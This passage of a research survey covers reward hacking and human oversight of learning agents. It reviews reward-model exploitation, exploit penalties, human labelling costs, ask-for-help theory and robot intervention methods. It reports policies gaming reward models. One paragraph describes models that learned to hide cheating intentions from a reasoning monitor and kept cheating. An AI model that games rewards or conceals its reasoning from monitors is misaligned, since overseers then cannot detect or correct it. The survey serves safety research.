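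Su and colleagues trained a video generator against a frozen reward model. With nothing to keep the generator close to real videos, the pictures began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100. The decline was slower when they also kept training the generator on real videos. Over 1,000 updates, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a standard measure of how many videos contain noticeable motion fell from 68 to 28. By update 500, the reward model scored generated videos above real ones. Su and colleagues conclude that the generator leaves the range of the reward model's training data within a few hundred updates.

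The CoRe method refits the reward model ten times for every update of the generator, each time on freshly generated videos. This is possible because no person has to judge the videos; the software treats each generated video as worse than a good real one for the same prompt. CoRe also uses pairs of real videos, one good and one bad, from an existing preference dataset, so that the reward model learns to measure quality and not just to tell real videos from generated ones.

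Constant refitting was not enough. The table gives results for two runs that refitted the reward model but lacked CoRe's main safeguards.

| Reward model | Generator update | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Refitted, no safeguards, faster learning | 350 | 83.7 | 62.7 |
| Refitted, no safeguards, faster learning | 450 | 16.7 | 57.6 |
| Refitted, no safeguards, slower learning | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 |
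| Refitted, no safeguards, slower learning | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 |

Both runs improved for a while and then collapsed into nearly still videos. Their scores for consistency between frames rose, as expected when there is little motion.

CoRe anchors training to real data in two ways. First, it stops pushing a generated video's score up once the video scores as high as the real video for the same prompt, which was already true in 44% of the generator's updates. In the runs that collapsed, training pushed every generated video towards a score of 0.9, which the generator never reached, so the pushing never stopped. Second, CoRe pulls the generated videos' internal features towards those of good real videos.

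CoRe's result at update 600 is promising, but the slower of the two other runs still had a motion score of 78 at update 400 and had collapsed by update 750. A longer run would be better evidence that the anchors prevent collapse rather than just postpone it.

The whole CoRe run took about two hours on four processors, so *F* in the formula above is an hour or two at most. People would have to notice the problem, label examples and refit the model within that time. Su and colleagues argue that methods that wait for new preference labels can't keep up here. Their automatic labels, however, have no obvious equivalent for norms. A generated video is usually worse than a good real one, but an agent's action isn't forbidden just because the agent chose it.

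### Penalties written during training

Automatic judges can also look for exploits directly. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present a method called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model frozen and adds penalties to it as training goes on:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour.
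2. It describes at most one new habit in a sentence or two, such as asking several questions at once.
3. A smaller language model checks every later response against the current list of habits.
4. The software subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for each habit it finds, and drops a penalty from the list when no response triggers it any more.

The team tested Dynalize on short stories and on a simulated counsellor, whose reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. When the counsellor was trained with the reward model alone, its rating on an outside benchmark, which runs from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39 by the end of training, while its reward kept rising. Eventually, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In the short-story task, almost every story ended up containing "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, the counsellor's rating peaked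 at 3.92 and finished at 3.84. These ratings came from a language model, and two other models that rated the same conversations also scored Dynalize higher.

Dynalize always added penalties after the policy had developed the habits they targeted. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew just as it did without Dynalize, until a penalty explicitly described that habit. Dynalize added 11 penalties to the counsellor's list in the first 100 steps and 9 in the second 100, so new habits did not clearly become rarer. Five of the 20 penalties concern much the same habit, giving long explanations of why a symptom matters or an exercise works. Either the policy kept producing variants that the existing wording didn't cover, or the language model described one habit several times.

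### Why retraining on the exploits did not end them

Dynalize produces a list of exploits and thousands of examples of each, which seems to be what is needed to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this with the counsellor. For each new training pair, they took two replies to the same conversation, one showing none of the listed exploits and the other showing at least one, and marked the first as better. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000, retrained the reward model on all of them, and trained a new policy against it.

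Exploitation returned after retraining, with the benchmark rating again rising and then falling while the reward kept rising. Accuracy on the reward model's test set had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so it did not indicate whether the retrained model was safer or still exploitable.

Baldo and colleagues report that most of the new policy's habits differed from the old ones, and conclude that a policy will probably find other weaknesses after each repair. But both lists name "stacked multi-part questions", and both include restating what the patient has just said before asking anything. Thousands of examples at best reduced these two habits.

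One new habit looks like a side effect of the repair. The old list had many ways to make a reply longer, while the new one includes replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", that end a conversation without warmth. The new pairs may have taught the reward model to prefer shorter replies.

How the team built the pairs may explain part of the failure. Every preferred reply had to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model, so replies that scored well because of errors Dynalize had not yet listed could enter the new data as good examples. A language model, not psychologists, judged the habits.

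Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but opening most replies that way is a fault. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't measure this, even with better pairs, just as the hospital robot's norm model couldn't tell the ward from the corridor. Exploitation still occurred when the reward model was also given the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation.

The experiment tested a single refit, after which the reward model was frozen again. It shows that one refit can fail even with many relevant examples, but not that repeated refits would fail. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the second and third refits brought further gains.

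### Repairs that change as little as possible

A refit that changes the model's verdicts only where they were wrong should open fewer new gaps. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, built this idea into their fitting method. They started from hand-written rewards rather than a norm model, in four simulated tasks with known exploits. In one, the reward is average traffic speed on a motorway, and the self-driving cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody else can join.

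Their method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that copies a few human drivers. A program that knows the true objective says which run is better. The software then fits a correction *g*, which it adds to the original reward, and the cycle repeats with all the comparisons so far. To fit *g*, it minimises

error on the comparisons + λ₁ × (size of *g* on pairs the original reward ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (size of *g* on the better run of each pair it ranked wrongly).

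The second term leaves the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the judge. The third corrects a wrong ranking by lowering the bad run's score instead of raising the good run's. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in other ways too. Without these two terms, the results were worse and less stable in all four tasks.

With them, the method matched or beat every alternative at the end of training. Several alternatives fluctuated or got worse as more comparisons came in, because a small change in the reward could produce a large change in the policy. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards also did well. In a task about giving insulin to a diabetic patient, however, training for longer than during the repairs eventually made the policy worse.

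Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that if a refit leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy, which suggests when an overseer might stop. If the policy were worse, the previous round's comparisons would have shown this, the repaired reward would favour the reference policy, and training would have moved away from the old behaviour. The proof assumes error-free comparisons that cover everything either policy might do, and training that always finds the best policy for the current reward. Because the result guarantees only that the policy is at least as good as the reference, a norm model would need a reference policy that follows the norm.

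### The missing test with human overseers

Programs or language models supplied the new labels in all these loops. None of the recent studies examines a norm model that people correct live while task reward pushes the agent to exploit the model's errors.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) comes closest to testing whether retraining keeps pace with an exploiting policy. Like Chirra and colleagues' method, theirs is a form of relabelling. Its norm model estimates how much each step contributed to a violation. The main results again use labels computed from the simulator's true costs. Low and colleagues also ran a small study with a human annotator on a simulated running robot, but they switched off the task reward, so the agent had nothing to gain from the model's errors.

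Live human correction is common in robot training, but it is often used to train the policy rather than the reward model. In *PAKT* (2026), an operator takes over a robot arm when its behaviour becomes unsafe or inefficient, and the software adds the corrected movements to the policy's training data. The reward comes from a separate learned classifier of task success.

Automatic labels make the loop fast enough to study, but they leave out human judgment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and its judge can come to rely on the same shortcuts if they adapt only to each other. It cites an experiment in which rewards that a model generated for itself often failed to produce a reliable judge without outside human preferences.

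### What favours the overseer and what favours the policy

Speed is the easiest of these factors to control. Designers can lower the learning rate or pause training at fixed intervals for an audit, which gives the overseer more time to review each change in the policy. A video generator that starts exploiting its reward model within a couple of hours would need a pause every few minutes, while the Road Runner agent would have needed only a few checks a day.

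How long an exploit goes undetected depends on how common it must be before anyone sees it. Dynalize accepts a new penalty only with evidence from at least two of the 16 prompts it samples, with two responses to each. If 1% of responses show some habit, one sample has only about a 4% chance of meeting that requirement, even if the language model recognises every instance. At 10%, the chance is about 84%. This is reasonable for a verbal tic, but the policy writes 512 responses per step, so a forbidden act that appeared in 1% of responses would occur about five times per step until it was detected.

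A policy may also learn to hide its exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which a monitor detected cheating on programming tasks by reading the model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat. Using a detector to train the policy can therefore make the detector less effective at catching exploits.

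An exploiting policy doesn't always outpace correction within a training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the training of two language models as agents. Before training, the developers used an agent to search for exploitable tasks, which they fixed over several rounds. During training, they regularly audited the agents' behaviour, and an automatic grader removed the reward from every confirmed exploit. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. That figure excludes exploits the audits missed, but the earlier fixes had already removed many opportunities for the policy to learn them.

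Whether retraining can catch up with an exploiting policy depends on how varied the possible exploits are. If there are only a few, as with the paddle in Pong or the delivery robot's two unblocked shortcuts, each correction leaves fewer to find. The counsellor's habits showed no such limit. But exploits that look different may still have something in common inside the reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to exploit a frozen reward model and a second network to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. Exploiting also transferred between domains, as a policy trained to cheat on code became more sycophantic without being rewarded for it.

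Resets help the overseer only if correction continues afterwards. Wolf and colleagues' resets worked in a loop that kept collecting labels on the latest policy. Without such a loop, restarting can make things worse, as it did in some games where Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model. After a reset, the overseer should expect new exploits as well as old ones, and needs to watch the new policy as closely as the first.

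## What correction costs in human time and how to reduce it

Watching a policy closely takes a lot of time, most of it spent on moments when nothing is wrong. After their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues wrote a formula for the overseer's time and concluded from it that their scheme, as built, would not scale to harder games.

### The cost of judging every frame

In their scheme, the overseer judges one observation after another, each consisting of a state and the action the agent proposes, until there are enough to train the blocker. The overseer's time *C* is therefore the time per label, *t*, multiplied by the number of observations. The blocker needs to see some minimum number of catastrophes, *N*(cat). If one observation in every ρ is a catastrophe, the overseer has to judge ρ × *N*(cat) observations, so

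*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*(cat).

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and 120 such attempts were enough. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human time.

The ratio was as low as 166 because the agent was a beginner that kept heading for the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away and tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. If the overseers had started with an agent that had already learned this in a similar game, teaching the blocker which paddle positions were forbidden would have taken them 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is 111 days of continuous work, or 333 eight-hour working days.

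Training a blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer, because the agent rarely makes the mistakes the blocker has to learn from. The overseers might still want a blocker for such an agent, since they can't be sure its safe behavior will carry over to the new game. Mistakes can also become rare within a single training run, as they did when the Space Invaders agent hid at the far side of one barrier.

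For online correction, this problem gets worse after the first round, because later labels come from a policy that already avoids most of what the overseer forbids. Exploits are an exception once the policy has settled on them, because they then happen often. At the height of its exploit, the Road Runner agent may have died about once every 200 frames. At Pong's labelling speed, an overseer could collect 120 examples of these deaths in 5.3 hours. Finding an exploit while it's still rare takes much more time.

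Correction also takes more human time when an agent needs skill to reach the danger. In all three games that Saunders and colleagues tested, the catastrophes could happen right at the start. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the player can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and they estimated that an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms. They put the overseer's time at a year or more. A year of oversight, day and night, allows about 0.32 seconds per frame. Working continuously at Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame would take two and a half years, and even at 0.1 seconds, which they regard as the limit of human speed, it would take 116 days.

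### Lowering each factor

Time per label has the least room for improvement. Reducing it from 0.8 seconds to the human limit would make labelling eight times faster. An automatic judge, such as the language model that wrote penalties during the counsellor's training, removes that limit, but the norm then depends on the judge's output instead of a person's opinion.

The blocker needs fewer catastrophes to train on if it learns more from each example. Saunders and colleagues suggested that overseers could explain what made an action catastrophic. Each label would take longer, but fewer labels might be enough. The grid-world agent that received reasons is an extreme case, since one stated reason could cover hundreds of states.

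The ratio ρ varies the most, from 166 to 100,000 in Pong alone. An agent could lower it by exploring systematically and aggressively early in training, while a person is there to block catastrophes. Engineers could also train an agent in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. If one in 20 of the Pong agent's proposals had been catastrophic, labelling would have taken 32 minutes. The ratio can't fall to 1, because the blocker still needs harmless examples. An untrained agent exploring recklessly may also make different mistakes from a skilled policy. The Road Runner agent found its fatal corner only after 16 million frames, and might never have found it by exploring recklessly early on.

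Prakash and colleagues use a hybrid method in which a planner chooses the agent's early actions, which reduces the total number of labels. In Island Navigation, they compared blockers trained on a planner's behaviour with blockers trained on an ordinary agent's behaviour.

| Steps labelled by a person | Accuracy, planner's behaviour | Accuracy, ordinary agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% |
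| 750 | 85% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% |

With the planner, 500 labels gave the same accuracy as 1,000 without it, and 1,000 did slightly better than 2,000 without it. The planner therefore saved roughly half the overseer's work. But most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, so the overseer sooner gets a blocker that interferes less with the task, though not necessarily a safer one.

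Prakash and colleagues also argue that their agent settles into good behaviour sooner, so it will act safely even when the blocker fails. The Pong agent casts doubt on this because it kept forgetting what it had learned about the forbidden zone.

### Asking only in novel or risky states

An overseer could also take breaks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person could leave while the agent walks through familiar rooms and come back when it is about to enter a new one. The novelty rule in Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback applies a similar idea to finished episodes. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rule that works while the robot is acting. Its robots learn by imitating a person's takeovers and have no task reward, so this is indirect evidence about norm models.

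They define the burden on the person as

burden = number of takeovers × (*L* + actions per takeover),

where *L* is the time it takes to switch attention to the robot and back, measured in time steps. To keep the burden low, the robot asks for help only in two kinds of state:

- Novel states are those where several policies, each trained on a different random sample of the person's data, disagree about what to do.
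- Risky states are those where a learned estimate gives the robot a poor chance of finishing the task.

Asking for help only in novel states would miss some states where help matters. A robot that feeds people brings a fork close to somebody's mouth many times a day, so the situation is familiar, but there is still no room for error.

The person chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that this share of the states the robot has visited so far exceeds it. After taking over, the person stays in control until their actions nearly match what the robot would do and the estimated risk has fallen below its median. This makes takeovers longer and less frequent.

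Hoque and colleagues compared their method with HG-DAgger on a simulated task in which a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. In HG-DAgger, a person watches continuously and decides when to take over.

| | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per episode | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Human actions per episode | 43.6 | 20.3 |
| Robot actions per episode | 60.0 | 97.1 |
| Success without help after training | 73% | 57% |

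ThriftyDAgger trained the better robot, but the person performed more than twice as many actions as with HG-DAgger. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less only if a switch of attention counts as more than about 38 time steps. However, the formula doesn't count time spent watching. With HG-DAgger, the person also has to watch the 97 steps the robot takes by itself, so an episode occupies them for about 117 steps. With ThriftyDAgger, they can do something else during the robot's 60 steps.

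In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game whenever no robot was requesting help. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and couldn't play. They performed nearly as many corrective actions with ThriftyDAgger (179) as with HG-DAgger (198). But ThriftyDAgger left them free for almost half of the session, and they found an average of 33 pairs of cards in that time. The robots also completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 9.2 compared with 5.1.

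The rule would need changes before it could help enforce a norm. An exploit usually succeeds at the task, so Hoque and colleagues' risk estimate would rate it as safe. The blocker's own score could replace that estimate, but that score is also wrong about exploits. The remaining criterion, novelty, can help only at the beginning. The top corner of the screen in Road Runner was probably novel on the agent's first few visits, and a request for help then might have stopped the habit from forming, but after enough visits the corner would no longer have counted as novel.

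Saunders and colleagues set a stricter standard. For any new kind of catastrophe, the software must either block the action or make sure a person is watching. Asking a person about a fixed share of states can't guarantee this, because the share depends on how much time the person has, not on how much danger there is.

### When asking for help can be enough

Whether any rule for asking could meet such a standard is partly a mathematical question. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a sequence of *T* situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never gets to see. The product of these probabilities over all *T* steps is the agent's chance of getting through without a catastrophe, and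 its regret is

(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe).

The goal is for the total risk over the whole sequence to approach zero as *T* grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero. This is a much stronger requirement than a limit on the average error, which is all that the regret argument for refitting a norm model guarantees.

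The agent can't learn by trial and error, because a single error may be irreversible. It therefore needs to apply the mentor's answers to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a nearby one. Specifically, they assume the difference in safety is at most a constant *L* (unrelated to the switching time above) times the distance between the two situations.

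Even with this assumption, they proved that asking rarely is not enough in general. For any agent whose share of questions goes to zero, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An example with invented numbers shows how:

1. The situations are points on a line between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. Which one is safe varies from section to section with no pattern.
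2. With *L* = 1, the wrong action's risk can be at most 1 in 20,000, in the middle of a section, and it averages 1 in 40,000.
3. The agent faces a million random situations and asks 1,000 questions. These cover at most a tenth of the sections, so in the remaining sections it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time.
4. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions. At an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

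Each mistake is nearly harmless, but the agent makes too many of them. The problem is unlearnable because the mentor's policy has no pattern, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to predict the answer in the next. Plaut and colleagues proved that the regret and the rate of questions both go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

They measure simplicity in two ways. The first is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If it is finite, the result holds as long as the situations are random enough and not too concentrated on a few points. The second is the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure for situations that an adversary picks one at a time. A rule with one unknown threshold, such as a speed limit, has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite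 Littlestone dimension. This difference matters for norm models because a policy learning to exploit one behaves more like the adversary than like a random source.

Their algorithm asks the mentor at random moments and gives more weight to the candidate policies that agree with the answers, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

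The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one number per situation would ask on up to 10% of a million steps. With ten numbers per situation, it would ask on up to 72% of them, and the bound would take 10⁴² steps to fall to 10%. A real agent might ask less, but the theorem shows only that an agent can become self-sufficient, not that it will do so in a useful amount of time.

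It also requires the mentor to be available at every step, answer before the agent has to act and always follow the same policy. The mentor may make mistakes, but the agent is then guaranteed only to be about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

The assumption about nearby situations fits some norms badly. In Pong, moving down is harmless when the paddle is just above the forbidden zone and catastrophic once it is at the edge. The safety of the same action drops from 1 to 0 within a few pixels, so *L* is very large. The regret bound grows in proportion to *L*.

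The agent in this model has no task except to avoid catastrophe. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), adds a reward and lets actions change later situations permanently. It proves that, under standard assumptions, an agent can earn a high reward while asking for help less and less often, without ever being reset.

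### Minutes of supervision on robots

Recent robot experiments took far less human time than these formulas might suggest. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch while a person held a joystick and took over when necessary. Each run had 2,000 steps at five steps per second, which is just under 7 minutes, but delays from the hardware and the training software extended it to up to 15 minutes.

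In a corridor, the delivery robot then drove straight in all 20 trials, passed a walking person in 18 of 20 and passed a fixed obstacle in 17 of 20. A robot trained only to imitate about the same number of recorded human steps succeeded 5, 9 and 10 times on the same tasks. The 7 minutes cover the whole session, including watching as well as correcting. There was no task reward, so these robots had no incentive to exploit anything.

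Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, simulated a robot arm fitting a window into an opening with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. An operator took over when the window was about to jam, and the software time-stamped every takeover. Over three hours of training, the takeovers totalled 12 minutes when the window started on a rack and 15 minutes when it started on the ground. The trained arm succeeded in all 100 test runs in both cases. HIL-SERL, an earlier method that also relies on operator takeovers, needed 20 and 26 minutes of them and reached success rates of 92% and 82%.

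One of their comparisons suggests that briefly delaying updates after offline training can save human time. Their robot arm first learned offline from 50 recorded demonstrations. It then practised for 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes, while the software stored the experience without updating anything. When they left out this waiting phase, takeover time rose from 12 to 40 minutes in one setting and from 15 to 28 in the other. They think the arm's estimates of future reward are inaccurate at first because they are fitted only to demonstrations, so updates based on them make the arm behave worse. They report one training run per method, so the exact figures may be partly due to luck.

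Those 12 and 15 minutes count only the time the operator spent moving the arm. They leave out the time spent watching for signs that the operator should step in, such as a stalled insertion or a loss of visible clearance. *I3L* (2026) measures effort similarly for mobile robots that handle objects, reporting the number of takeovers, their duration and the share of frames they fill.

### Software that decides when to step in

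Learned intervention agents take over part of the operator's job as well. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, start from the observation that much of the help people give a robot during training has nothing to do with danger. The robot is simply stuck. Their software estimates progress *V* on a scale from 0 to 1 and computes a score for being stuck,

*R* = (1 − *V*) × (weighted sum of recent shortfalls in progress),

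where a shortfall is the amount by which one step's progress falls below an expected rate, and older steps count for less.

Suppose the expected rate is 0.02 per step and *V* is 0.3. Ignoring the weights, ten steps without progress give *R* = 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A single slip of 0.05 in an otherwise normal run gives 0.7 × 0.07, or about 0.05. The software can therefore ignore a brief setback but intervene when the robot stays stuck. It looks up a similar past failure in its memory, finds a good state that followed it and steers the robot towards that state.

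On five tasks with a real robot arm, the human share of control fell from 34.3% of steps with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. Deng and colleagues leave rare, unsafe and unfamiliar failures to people, and those are the failures that matter most for norms. An agent making good progress on the task through an exploit would keep *R* low, so the software would not interrupt it.

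*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed trigger with a scheduler that learns during training what should control the arm. It chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a recorded demonstration, and a program that plans the task from the objects' positions. The scheduler loses some reward when it uses the controller or the program, which discourages unnecessary help. The software also occasionally turns both off for a while to test what the policy can do alone.

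People controlled the arm for only 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, and average success was 89.7% against 83.7%. The robot still had help in 56% of steps, nearly all of it from the two automatic helpers. In a ring-moving task, the policy's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

Some of the human work had moved to before training, when engineers have to supply the planning program's building blocks. Without that program, success fell to zero on both tasks that Lin and colleagues used for this comparison. An equivalent for norms would be a hand-written rule for acceptable behaviour, and people often train a norm model to avoid writing one.

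Intervention rates are also hard to compare between studies. In the whiteboard-wiping task, people controlled the arm for 30.5% of HIL-SERL's steps in the first study and 63.1% in the second, although both studies used the same model of arm and kind of controller. Operators who step in sooner or keep control longer can change the rate even when the method stays the same.

### Watching and correcting

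The table separates the two kinds of time. For studies that report only takeovers, we assume in the last column that someone watched all of training.

| Task | Time correcting | Time watching and correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, Saunders and colleagues | 96 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Mobile robots, Peng and colleagues | Not separated | 7 minutes |
| Window from a rack, Jin and colleagues | 12 minutes | Up to 3 hours |
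| Window from the ground, Jin and colleagues | 15 minutes | Up to 3 hours |
| Moving a ring, Lin and colleagues | 24 seconds | Up to 131 minutes |
| Inserting a USB plug, Lin and colleagues | 17 seconds | Up to 29 minutes |

The Pong figure of 96 seconds is the time the overseer spent on the 120 catastrophes, at 0.8 seconds each. If Saunders and colleagues had counted only corrections, their scheme would seem to need about as little human time as the newest ones. They counted every frame the overseer looked at, which is why their estimates for harder games run to months and years.

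How much of the last column is necessary depends on whether a person or the software has to notice the danger. Lin and colleagues kept human override as a safety measure, and people used it mainly early in training, when the policy was still likely to enter unsafe states. The override works only if somebody sees such a state coming, so if one can occur at any time, 24 seconds of correction may require two hours of attention. If the software reliably called for help, the person could leave the room. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that neither an operator's judgment nor a learned rule for calling the operator has been shown to catch every unsafe state. It recommends saving human attention for moments such as an irreversible contact, a state outside the training data or a disagreement between measures of success.

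In some tasks, the person doesn't have to respond immediately. Saunders and colleagues suggested that when an action seems likely to lead somewhere new, the software could block it and send it to a person to judge when they have time. A delivery robot can wait at the kerb for ten minutes for an answer, and one person could answer for many robots. Driving on a motorway doesn't allow that delay, so someone has to be watching the car before a decision is needed.

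## When the human corrections are wrong

An overseer who watches every moment can still give the wrong correction. The software stores the mistake alongside the correct labels, and every later refit trains on it again. The norm model may then repeat the mistake in every similar situation the agent meets.

Some mistakes are slips, such as pressing the wrong key, and the same person would probably judge the next similar case correctly. Sometimes the decision is right but comes too late, so the software attaches it to the wrong action. An overseer may also make a judgment that they would repeat and defend but that differs from the norm the designers intended, as the Atari labellers who favoured hitting the ball over scoring consistently did.

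### Five missed catastrophes out of 120

Slips do little harm when many correct labels cover the same kind of case. The Atari contractors' mistakes, for example, did serious harm in only one game. Research on the automatic checkers that grade language models' answers during training also supports this. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of their errors. One model scored 72.0% on a set of maths problems after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

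Errors that a policy could trigger reliably did far more damage. When a checker wrongly approved answers containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

If a person makes a random mistake when correcting an agent, a norm model fitted to that correction can repeat the wrong verdict whenever the same situation comes up.

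Suppose an overseer labels 19,920 frames of an invented game, and 120 of them show catastrophes, the same proportion as in Pong. The overseer catches the 115 catastrophes that happen on an open road but misses the 5 in a corner of the screen where the overseer rarely looks. More than 99.9% of all the labels are correct, and so are 96% of the labels on catastrophes. But the overseer has labeled every catastrophic action in the corner as acceptable, so the blocker permits those actions. Testing the blocker on held-back labels won't reveal the error, because the same overseer produced them.

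During labelling, the agent died in the corner about once in 4,000 frames. If dying there earns points, training will make it common. At one death per 200 frames, roughly the rate of the unsupervised Road Runner agent, 12 hours of play at 60 frames per second would contain about 13,000 deaths. If the 5 mistakes had been among the labels for deaths on the road instead, 110 correct labels would have outweighed them.

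Random slips would almost never cluster in one corner like this, and these did only because they had a common cause. When catastrophes are varied, though, even scattered slips can do harm. If 20 of the 120 catastrophes are each the only example of their kind, 5 random slips have about a 60% chance of falling on at least one of them, which leaves the blocker with no correct example of that kind.

For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues looked for mistakes by reviewing episodes and by checking frames where the trained blocker's output differed from the label. Checking these frames finds an isolated wrong label among similar frames that are labeled correctly, but it misses the mistakes in the corner, where the blocker's output matches the labels. A reviewer could still spot the deaths there in a recording. In Road Runner, 20 minutes of correcting labels reduced the death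 rate by a factor of twenty.

They also gave the blocked and allowed frames equal total weight in training. In the invented game, a blocked frame would count about 170 times as much as an allowed one, so one correctly labelled death in the corner could outweigh four wrong labels. Reweighting can't help if the overseer misses all five deaths.

### Reactions that come too late

If every action the overseer allows counts as acceptable, a late block means that the actions that should have been blocked earlier are wrongly labeled acceptable. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, saw such delays when people supervised a simulated car. Sometimes the person didn't react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect delays to grow as the policy improves and people come to trust it.

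An experiment isolated the effect of delay by training a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of correction data with different delays, using a program as the overseer. Average reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones, and runs with long delays ended early about three times as often. Late corrections show the agent how to escape danger but not how to avoid it. They can also penalise a correct action, which probably explains why the self-driving car never left its starting point.

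In their remedy, the overseer rates how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that has happened or can no longer be prevented. The software then compares stretches of driving and counts one that provoked a takeover as worse than one that did not, provided the overseer was at least as tolerant during the stretch with the takeover. From these comparisons it learns a cost function, which is close to a norm model.

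On a simulated motorway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections. The figure rose to 58% when the software used the tolerance level it had requested instead of the person's own rating. These policies were trained without a task reward, so they had no incentive to exploit gaps in the cost function.

Earlier and more frequent intervention isn't always better. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that in very uncertain states, letting a robot explore within safety limits often works better than guiding it frequently.

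### Corrections as hints

Even a prompt correction can be poor. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, in 24 training runs. To judge their corrections, the team trained reference models that estimated how far each action would leave the robot from success. By that measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before.

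The measure tracks only task progress, so a correction that slowed the robot to keep it within a norm would score lower. Teegavarapu and colleagues also think people sometimes pursued a different but workable strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. Recognising a forbidden action may be easier than steering a gripper, so people overseeing norms could do better than these figures suggest.

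The team's method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It adds a small bonus *b* to the reward for each step under human control and keeps two estimates of future reward:

*Q*(task) ← *r* + γ × *Q*(task) at the next step

*Q*(guided) ← *r* + *b* + γ × *Q*(task) at the next step

Here *r* is the task reward and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The policy learns mainly from *Q*(guided) and is also weakly trained to copy the person. As takeovers become rarer, so do the bonuses, and the task reward determines what the robot does.

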